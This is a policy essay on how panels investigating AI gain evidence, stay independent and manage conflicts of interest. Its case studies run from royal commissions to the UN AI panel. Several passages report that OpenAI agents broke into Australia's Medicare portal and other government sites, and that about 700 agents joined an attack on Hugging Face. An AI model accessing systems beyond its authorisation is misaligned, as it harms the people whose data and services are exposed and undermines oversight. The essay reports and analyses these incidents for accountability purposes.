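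If a witness refuses to answer a lawful question, the chair can jail them for up to three months or fine them up to A$1,000. Each day of refusal counts as a separate offence. A fine of that size is too small to deter a company like OpenAI, so the penalties mainly threaten individuals whom the commission can reach.

Compulsion can also help witnesses who want to talk. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be afraid to volunteer information, but a summons legally requires an answer. The Act gives witnesses the same immunities they would have in the state's Supreme Court, and it prevents other courts from using their answers against them. This protection would also apply to an executive who admitted to the commissioners that he had hidden an incident, so prosecutors would have to prove it with other evidence.

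When a commission starts, the state's archivists often order public agencies to keep relevant records they would otherwise destroy, as State Records of South Australia's *Royal Commissions and Commissions of Inquiry* explains. The 1917 Act has no equivalent for a company's logs, so commissioners who expect to need the logs should summon them early.

Ann Vanstone reviewed South Australia's 1917 Act in 2020 and recommended replacing it with a law that provided for three levels of inquiry. The state government consulted on a draft in 2021, according to YourSAy's *Changing South Australia's Royal Commissions Laws* (2021). It was still using the 1917 Act in January 2026.

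The AI commissioners may make little use of these powers, because the consultation programme described in the Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) relies on voluntary participation. Information Age reported that South Australia has also signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on skills, research and investment. The agreement gives OpenAI a reason to help the inquiry, but it may also make the state less willing to risk a public dispute with the company.

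### Where the powers run out

A South Australian commission may not be able to compel an AI company in San Francisco to give evidence. In 2018 it was unclear whether one could compel even Australian federal officials. Bret Walker, a barrister, was leading a South Australian royal commission on the Murray–Darling Basin, a river system that several states share. He summoned federal officials, including staff of the authority that manages the basin, and the federal government asked the High Court to stop him.

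The High Court of Australia's *The Commonwealth of Australia & Anor v. Commissioner Bret Walker SC & Anor* (2018) raised the questions of whether the 1917 Act allowed a commissioner to summon federal officials or residents of other states and, if so, whether the Act was constitutional. Walker rejected press reports that he could not compel witnesses from other states, according to Farmonline's *High stakes for Commonwealth in SA Basin Plan royal commission*. In the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2018), the state government called the power to obtain evidence from other states important. InDaily's *CSIRO staff opt out of River Murray royal commission* (2018) reported that some scientists at CSIRO, the national science agency, refused to testify until the court had ruled.

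The court never ruled. Walker had to report by February 2019, and he said the slow court case would not matter if the state gave him more time. The state's attorney-general, Vickie Chapman, replied that he had enough evidence from other sources (InDaily, 2018). She refused the extension, Walker gave up questioning the officials, and the federal government dropped its case, according to The New Daily's *Murray-Darling High Court challenge dropped; commission won’t cross-examine bureaucrats* (2018).

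An AI company could do the same to the present commissioners, who have only nine months. It would only have to keep the case going until July 2027, even if it eventually lost. The Act also requires someone to serve a summons on the witness in person. The commissioners could serve one on a developer's staff in Adelaide, but those employees might not have access to the logs. Getting records from California would probably require the company's consent or help from American authorities.

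A federal royal commission would have wider reach inside Australia, and the states can give it their powers too. In January 2026, for example, South Australia's governor commissioned Virginia Bell, who was leading the federal inquiry that followed the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach, according to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *South Australia Letters Patent* (2026). A joint inquiry on AI could avoid most of Walker's difficulties, but it would still face the problem of records held abroad.

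Trade secrets are another limit. The 1917 Act excuses witnesses from revealing "any secret process of manufacture". Its drafters presumably had factories in mind, but a developer could argue that its training methods are such a process. The argument would be weaker for test results and incident logs, which record what a model did rather than how the company made it.

Companies can also claim legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice or litigation. The South Australian Act does not mention privilege, and Australian courts generally assume that it survives unless a law clearly removes it. The federal Royal Commissions Act (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026) has separate sections on privilege and self-incrimination. Privilege matters for AI because companies often have lawyers run the investigation into an incident, and that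 investigation may produce the best account of what went wrong. But the law firm Lander & Rogers warns that a lawyer's involvement alone does not make a document privileged.

Governments can also withhold evidence by claiming public interest immunity for documents whose release would harm the public. They may classify test results that show how a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and a state commission cannot declassify a federal document. South Australia's commissioners could not investigate the Medicare breach in any case, because the state left cyber security out of their terms of reference. The Law Handbook's *Royal Commissions* notes that a commission cannot go beyond its terms of reference.

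### American commissions with and without subpoenas

The Kemeny commission on Three Mile Island and the Deepwater Horizon commission both investigated an industrial accident for a president, but only Kemeny's had subpoena power, which Congress granted within weeks of the commission's creation. Its staff took more than 150 formal depositions. The commission also learned that an engineer at the company that designed the reactor had warned colleagues, 13 months before the accident, that operators might shut off emergency cooling too early. The warning never reached the plant. An AI commission would want to find internal messages like this one.

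In June 2010 the House of Representatives voted almost unanimously to give the Deepwater Horizon commission subpoena power, but Republicans in the Senate blocked it. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, complained that he could not resolve conflicts between witnesses' accounts without putting them under oath.

The Deepwater Horizon commission still obtained some damaging evidence. Halliburton, which had supplied the cement meant to seal the well, gave the commission test records and samples of the ingredients. The oil company Chevron then tested a similar mixture for the commission and could not make it stable. Halliburton's records showed that some of its own tests before the explosion had also failed.

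The companies had reasons to help. Another federal investigation of the spill did have subpoena power, so refusing the commission would not have kept much secret for long. BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner were also blaming one another, and each could gain by giving evidence against the others. Companies would less often have this incentive in an AI inquiry, because one developer usually trains the model, runs it and keeps the logs.

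A commission with subpoena power may still not get all the evidence it wants. In 2003, the 9/11 Commission used a subpoena to obtain records that the Federal Aviation Administration had failed to hand over when asked. But the White House allowed only a few of the commission's representatives to read the president's daily intelligence briefings. A commission on AI could have to bargain for access to classified evidence in a similar way.

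### New York's task force on automated decisions

Public agencies can be as secretive as companies. In 2017 a New York City councillor, James Vacca, proposed making agencies publish the source code of the software they used to make decisions about people. After objections, the council instead created a task force to study these "automated decision systems", such as software that assigns school places. The law that set it up did not require agencies to disclose information that would reveal suppliers' secrets or interfere with policing.

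Mayor Bill de Blasio convened the task force in May 2018. City officials filled all three chair and co-chair posts (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The members also included academics such as Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). Before the appointments, Cahn, Narayanan and boyd had urged the city to exclude agencies that faced lawsuits or public criticism over automated decision systems, including the police department.

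New York City's task force on automated decision systems repeatedly asked for a list of the systems the city used. According to a press report reposted by Low (2019), city representatives replied that compiling one would be too exhaustive. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) adds that agencies were used to keeping the details of suppliers' technology secret, and quotes an account that delays had turned into "outright denials" by the spring of 2019. Under questioning, task force members confirmed that they still had no list, and they also could not agree on what counted as an automated decision system (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2019).

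These problems made each other worse. The members had to define the systems without examples, and an agency could say that it did not know what to put on the list because it had no definition.

The task force's November 2019 report offered general principles and procedures. It contained no agreed definition and no recommendations about particular systems, which some members had hoped for, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. The critics' shadow report, published by the AI Now Institute (2019), called the public record of the process "insufficient". In *NYC ADS Task Force briefing documents*, Feathers later asked the mayor's data office for the papers that agencies had given the task force. An answer was due in April 2021, but the request's tracking page lists an estimated completion date of May 2024.

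After the task force reported, de Blasio created a city post to manage policy on algorithms. Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report, dismissed it as an effort to look active. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) pointed out that nothing guaranteed the new officer a full list of systems either. Councillor Peter Koo then introduced a bill requiring every agency to report its systems each year, and a version of it became law in 2022. The task force had spent 18 months asking for this information, but the city's agencies had little to gain by helping and faced no penalty for refusing, so a law was needed to obtain it.

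### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board got much better evidence, even though it could not issue subpoenas or fines. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, partly on the model of the federal board that investigates plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 members from federal agencies and the private sector. A department official chaired it, with a Google executive as deputy.

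The board's best-known report, from April 2024, concerned an intrusion into Microsoft's email service the previous summer. Hackers whom the board linked to China had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. Microsoft cooperated with the review, but the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

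In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial digital key. That November it told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. Without the board, the public might have gone on believing the original explanation.

In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It had good commercial reasons to cooperate, because the federal government was a victim of the intrusion and a major customer. The State Department had detected the hackers itself, so Microsoft could not have kept the intrusion secret.

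The board was less effective in other ways. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had entered several federal agencies, but it never reviewed that attack. In 2023 his administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including everyone on the board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and had not yet reported. A law would have made the board harder to close, and subpoena power would have mattered most with a company that had less to lose than Microsoft by refusing to cooperate.

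### How the facts about the Medicare breach came out

An OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, and nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

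Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Anthropic told the same hearing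 that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none (Information Age covered both companies' evidence). The committee had no independent way to check either company's search.

The hearing focused on what OpenAI had done. The government's delays became clearer on 23 November, when the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They confirmed that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator had learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. They also showed that government staff were worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Ministers had little reason to volunteer any of this, and OpenAI could not have known most of it.

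AI companies have been less forthcoming with Australian legislators when they had nothing to apologise for. In 2024 a Senate committee complained of the "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" about topics such as the use of copyrighted and private data, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. By October 2026, OpenAI needed to repair its reputation with a government that was about to regulate it, and this probably did more to make the company talk than any power the committee had.

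OpenAI and Anthropic both told the 2026 hearing that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. A reporting deadline would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email, but it would not have helped in the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had apparently not found the breach.

### Outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack

By contrast, Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Because the attack was already public, OpenAI was then under pressure to explain it. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, investigated independently, as did Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Both published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI.

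METR examined the agents' reasoning and the messages they had sent one another in what it called a "brief independent investigation". Only OpenAI could supply much of this material. Australian officials investigating the Medicare breach had their own server records, which can show what an agent did but not its reasoning. OpenAI also offered them a briefing and "supporting evidence".

There is some reason to trust METR's independence. It has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Its report reflected badly on OpenAI, finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But METR could not summon OpenAI's staff, question them on oath or seize records the company chose not to provide. A group that relies on companies for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since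 promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies, which would make access depend less on a public scandal.

These cases suggest that a panel gets useful evidence when the law compels the holder to provide it or when the holder expects to gain by cooperating. Microsoft, Halliburton and OpenAI all helped investigators after outsiders knew that something had gone badly wrong. The Medicare email is a partial exception, because OpenAI reported a breach that nobody else had found. But OpenAI found it during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and waited about a month before telling anyone in Australia.

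A panel that relies on voluntary cooperation is least likely to get evidence of failures that outsiders have not noticed, such as a dangerous test result or an AI agent that staff stopped just in time. A company has little to gain by revealing these. To get this evidence, a commission would need a summons it could enforce in the jurisdiction where the records are held, or employees who could safely come forward.

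Before it starts work, a panel without compulsory powers can still ask the company to let it choose which records it reviews, interview staff without their managers present, and publish without the company's approval. If it publishes the company's answers to those requests with its findings, readers can judge how much the company allowed it to see.

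## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the members

A government can influence a panel's findings by choosing its members, and a company can influence them later by choosing which records the panel sees. People who call a panel independent may mean that its members have no stake in the companies they are studying, or that the government that appointed them cannot punish them for an unwelcome report. A panel should also be accountable to the public, so that outsiders can see how it reached its conclusions and challenge it if it breaks its own rules.

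A panel can be independent of companies, independent of the government or accountable to the public without being all three. The Cyber Safety Review Board was independent enough of Microsoft to publish a damning report on the company, but the Trump administration could still dismiss every member. Congress gave members of the National Security Commission on AI seats for the life of the commission, which protected them from an administration that disliked their advice, but several worked for companies that sold technology to the government. A retired judge who owns no shares in AI companies may be independent of both industry and ministers, but voters cannot remove her, and in some countries the government does not have to reply to her report.

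### Openness, fairness and the right to a reply

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) sets the main rules for advisory panels. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents, and neither the official who appoints it nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. The committee must announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and make its papers available, with exceptions for classified and other protected material. Within a year of a public report from a presidential committee, the president or a delegate must give Congress either proposals for action or reasons for taking none. The act sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

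Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the duty of balance, because the act does not say which points of view count. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington enforced it against President Trump's commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement. He ruled that the commission had broken the act and let the Justice Department publish its report only with a notice saying so. A commission on frontier AI drawn entirely from AI developers would run the same risk, but a successful lawsuit might only add a similar notice to its report.

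Royal commissions and statutory inquiries can ruin reputations, so much of the law on them protects the people they investigate. In 1979 an Air New Zealand airliner on a sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. Justice Peter Mahon, the royal commissioner, found that the airline had changed the plane's programmed route without telling the crew. He also accused its executives of "an orchestrated litany of lies". In 1983 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, let his finding about the route stand, but held that he had no evidence of an organised deception and should have given the people he accused a chance to answer.

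British inquiries must now send a warning letter to anyone they plan to criticise significantly, and wait for a reply. A British inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would have to warn OpenAI's managers before it blamed them. This would help catch mistakes, but it would also give a company with many lawyers several more months to argue. Commissioners must also be careful about what they say in public. In 2008 a Canadian court threw out a commission's findings about the former prime minister Jean Chrétien, partly because the commissioner had disparaged him in interviews before the inquiry was over.

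The UK's Inquiries Act also bars a minister from appointing anyone with a direct interest in the subject, or a close association with an interested party, unless the appointment could not reasonably be seen as affecting the inquiry's impartiality. Courts can protect an inquiry from the government that created it. In 2023 the High Court ruled against ministers who had tried to avoid giving the UK's Covid-19 inquiry unedited WhatsApp messages.

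A government that loses patience with an inquiry can often end it. In 1997 Canada's government cut short an inquiry into the conduct of its troops in Somalia, where soldiers had tortured a teenager to death. The commissioners had not finished investigating whether senior officials had covered up what happened. An appeal court upheld the government's decision. In Britain a minister who stops a statutory inquiry must tell Parliament why.

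British ministers do not have to respond to an inquiry's recommendations, but an organisation that receives a coroner's warning about a risk of future deaths must reply within 56 days. A law creating an AI commission could copy that rule and extend it to any company the commission names.

### The lawsuit against the National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on AI had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings by September 2019, all closed to the public, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group. The commission had published no agendas or minutes. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, and sued about two weeks later.

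In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first considered whether the commission was covered by the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release existing records on request. The government argued that the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden pointed out that Congress had called it an "establishment in the executive branch", a phrase from the Freedom of Information Act's definition of an agency. In the same defence act, Congress had expressly exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from releasing its records, so it could have exempted the AI commission too.

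The government then argued that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this in its second ruling in the case, on 1 June 2020. An agency has to hand over existing records on request, while an advisory committee has to announce meetings and publish papers as it goes along, and the judge saw no reason why one body could not do both. The government also argued that FACA excludes committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The judge replied that the commissioners belonged to a temporary body, had other jobs and met as a full group only every other month.

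By the time the commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, it had given EPIC thousands of pages of records (EPIC, *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*, 2020). The records included a report on best practice for advisory commissions, which the commission had received in early 2019. EPIC (2020) noted that the report made no recommendations on transparency or public participation. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

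The rulings came late in the commission's work. Its first public meeting took place almost two years after Congress created it and little more than seven months before its final report. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, records that the commission had already published its first set of recommendations in March. Congress included some of the commission's early proposals in the defence act passed at the start of 2021, so the public had only a few months to follow the discussion before they became law.

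Secrecy does not seem to have much reduced either commission's influence. The Solarium Commission, which had an exemption, also got many of its proposals into the same act. Politicians who want results may therefore see little reason to insist on openness, and the public may have to rely on a law that outsiders can enforce. EPIC's case concerned only meetings and records, so it did not address the question of balance.

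### The chair's investments

Open meetings would have told the public little about the commissioners' finances. The commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than his colleagues' disclosures, and the government withheld all of it when EPIC requested records. *Playing Both Sides*, an article for EPIC (Winters, 2022), lists Schmidt's stakes in several AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military.

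In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary about press reports on Schmidt's holdings. According to Warren (2022), Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI, some of which won federal contracts while he chaired the commission. The Air Force selected Rebellion Defense for contracts with a ceiling of $950 million. Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. He disclosed this to the government, but the public learned of the investment's connection with his official work only when CNBC reported it in October 2022.

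CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law, according to Newsio's reprint of its report. The commission was meant to include people from industry. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, told CNBC that the investments were "absolutely a conflict of interest" but technically legal.

One reason may be the wording of the law. Federal advisers commit a crime if they take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, but ethics regulations exclude from that term broad policy choices that affect a large and varied group of people. An adviser who helped award a contract to a company he owned would be committing a crime, but he could probably urge Congress to spend billions more on AI in general. Most of an AI commission's work is broad policy advice of this kind.

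It was also unclear who was responsible for checking members' conflicts of interest. Warren asked the Defense Department, among other things, whether Schmidt had received a waiver or advice to sell his stake in Beacon. Congress had funded the commission with $10 million from the department's budget, but the commission was not part of the department, as McFadden had noted in 2019.

It is much harder to show that the investments changed the advice. The commission called for more federal spending on AI, which could have benefited its chair, Eric Schmidt. But its founding act required it to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI, so a commission with no investors might well have made the same recommendation. Some of his interests may even have conflicted with the commission's advice. While it was warning about China, Schmidt's private foundation put nearly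 $17 million into a fund that feeds into a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings, according to Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024). Schmidt's later organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project. Drafts of the commission's recommendations, with each member's comments, would be better evidence of influence than a list of shares.

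### The UN scientific panel

The UN tried to prevent some of these problems when it set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) required an open call for candidates, from whom the secretary-general would recommend 40 for the assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could be a UN employee. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their three-year terms. They serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries.

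Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates (Inquirer Plus). On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the secretary-general's list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN, even though the list included two Americans (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

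The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara. They include Silvio Savarese, who has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Governments have a more direct role in the safety report because each country nominates someone to its advisory panel. Some have sent officials, including France's national coordinator for AI (UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*).

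The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, in time for that month's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. UN News (2026) called the panel "fully independent".

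A week later five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden disputed that description. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and did not doubt its members' integrity. Their complaint was that readers had no way to check. They made five main objections:

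1. The report names its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests.
2. It is unclear whether governments can influence the panel's text or its agenda.
3. The report smooths over disagreement, noting only that no member endorses every point.
4. It warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.
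5. It concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its most prominent members study, without explaining why it gives less attention to the harm that existing systems do.

The strongest objection is that the resolution requires members to declare their interests but does not require anyone to publish the declarations. A government deciding how seriously to take a risk also needs to know whether five members doubted it or 35 did.

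The worry about governments is weaker. The resolution gives states no power to approve or amend the panel's reports, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. It also lets the panel set up its own working groups and choose topics for short briefs. But the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate at a review in its 2027–28 session, before the members' terms end, which gives members a reason not to offend too many governments. A few donors could also gain influence. Spain helped lead the negotiations that created the panel, offered to host its first in-person meeting and then contributed money. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

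The panel would struggle to do without evidence from developers, who hold most of it. It could still state which findings came only from a developer and which an outsider had confirmed. An emphasis on catastrophe might reflect the members' interests or a sound judgement about what matters most. Publishing how they chose topics would help readers tell which. The article discloses that one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

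*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for an Oxford University research group, recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, though former employees could serve. Each of four working groups would also have 15 to 20 members, including up to three experts with industry ties. Companies would otherwise give their views through an advisory council.

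Morse and colleagues proposed that a separate council of 40 governments approve the experts and the annual report. The council could change the text by a two-thirds vote, and any member could add a footnote recording its dissent. They thought governments would be more likely to use a report they had endorsed. The UN allowed industry scientists onto its panel and kept governments out of the drafting. The proposed panel would have been more independent of companies than the UN's, but governments could have rewritten its report.

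### Panels that companies join or create

A second UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission, began work in Geneva a week after the scientific panel reported. The UN and the International Telecommunication Union, its agency for digital technology, convened the commission and scheduled its first meeting for 8 July 2026. Common Dreams named Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, as co-chairs. The other early members it listed include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, co-founders of Anthropic and Cohere, the president of Estonia and officials from several other countries.

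Benioff said the commission would start with AI infrastructure, uses of AI in areas such as health and education, and "trust and safety". A commission like this can be useful because its members can commit their own companies to action. Nvidia could supply chips to a poor country without waiting for a law. But several members would profit if governments followed advice to build more infrastructure, and the commission is badly placed to judge whether its members' models are safe. It could do more good by publishing specific commitments with dates than by assessing risk.

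OpenAI announced a different kind of panel on 29 September 2026, when it apologised for the Medicare breach. The task force would be based in Australia and use local expertise to help control AI agents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI also promised support for government work through credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services.

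The experts on OpenAI's task force may give it good technical advice, but their value as a check on the company depends on terms that OpenAI would have to publish. These include who chose them, whether they can see incident logs, whether they can report without OpenAI's approval and whether it can dismiss them. If OpenAI controls all of these, the task force can only advise it.

Other companies' panels show how much the terms matter. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then closed it nine days later after thousands of employees protested against one of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, followed its AI ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced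 plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had no power to stop the drones, but because its members' names and views were public, they could embarrass the company by leaving.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, created an Oversight Board to rule on disputed posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust that pays the members, and it cannot remove a member for a decision it dislikes. It must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the board's advice on general policy.

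| Panel | Who chose the members | Who pays | Who can end it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian AI royal commission | The state government | The state | The state government | The terms of reference, public consultations and the report |
| National Security Commission on AI | Mostly leaders of congressional committees | Congress | Congress, by changing the law | Reports and, after the court rulings, meetings and many records |
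| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The UN, three governments and a private fund | The General Assembly | Reports and donors' names |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose the rest | A trust that Meta funds | Meta, by not renewing the money | Rulings, policy advice and Meta's replies |

### Using experts who have ties to industry

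Excluding everyone with a link to the companies would leave out much of the current technical knowledge. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2024 that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Academics often depend on companies for funding, computing power or access to models. Even the South Australian commission, which has no power to regulate developers, includes a member who has worked with OpenAI.

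A panel can learn from the companies' engineers without giving them a vote. The engineers can testify, answer written questions and correct technical errors in a draft. But the members must know enough to notice an evasive answer. Former employees are useful as members for this reason, and their knowledge of training methods may stay current for a year or so, though many still hold shares in their old company. A panel could ask them to sell the shares before they join.

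Research on drug regulation gives some idea of how much financial ties affect advice. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues, examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes on a product less favourable to it, but would not have reversed any.

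In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had a 63% chance of voting for it, against 52% for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An AI panel investigating one developer might therefore prefer a consultant who has worked for several. That would help less with general rules on frontier AI, because all the developers share an interest in avoiding costly ones.

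Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest and the easiest to adopt. Tucker and colleagues compare three versions. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish each member's interests in full.

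Publishing conflicts of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average, compared with about $16 from advisers with no conflict. When the advisers had to disclose the conflict, their suggestions rose to about $24, and the people they advised did not discount them nearly enough. The participants were students, and scientists with reputations to protect may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to have someone act on declarations as well as publish them.

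Members with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves, which means sitting out the decision. When the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft, its deputy chair, an executive at Microsoft's competitor Google, recused herself and another member took her place. Recusal works well for an inquiry into one company. But a Google executive on a commission about frontier AI would have to recuse herself from almost every discussion, so it would be simpler to invite her as a witness.

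When an outside body nominates the members, whoever wants the advice has less power over who gives it. American agencies often pay the National Academies, a private scientific institution, for a study, and the academies choose the committee. By law, the academies must let the public comment on the people they propose. They may keep a member with a conflict of interest only if they judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it. An AI commission could adopt the same rule. It would then have to explain why nobody else had the knowledge it needed. There is little evidence on whether outside nomination produces better advice, and the nominators have interests too. A scientific academy may favour eminent professors over a younger engineer who knows the latest models.

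Published dissent protects a minority on the panel and can be the most valuable part of a report. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, threatened to take his name off its report unless it included his own observations on the shuttle's reliability. In the resulting appendix, he wrote that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the fleet retired in 2011.

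Tama found that politicians trust unanimous reports more. A commission whose members disagree could keep some of that trust by making unanimous recommendations where its members sincerely agree and printing each member's own estimate of the risks. Readers would then see that people who disagreed about the likelihood of a catastrophe still supported the same safeguards, which might make the case for those safeguards more persuasive.

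## Panels that supervised a technology before there was a law

Careful rules on membership can make a panel's advice more trustworthy, but they don't give it authority over the people it studies. Oversight usually comes from a statute, but two panels came close to it without one. From 1976 American biologists followed a federal advisory committee's rules on genetic engineering, and from 1985 British doctors and scientists applied to a voluntary authority for licences to work on human embryos. Neither panel could fine anyone or close a laboratory, so both relied on other institutions to punish people who ignored them.

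### Recombinant DNA in the United States

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into these bacteria. He postponed the experiment after another biologist asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

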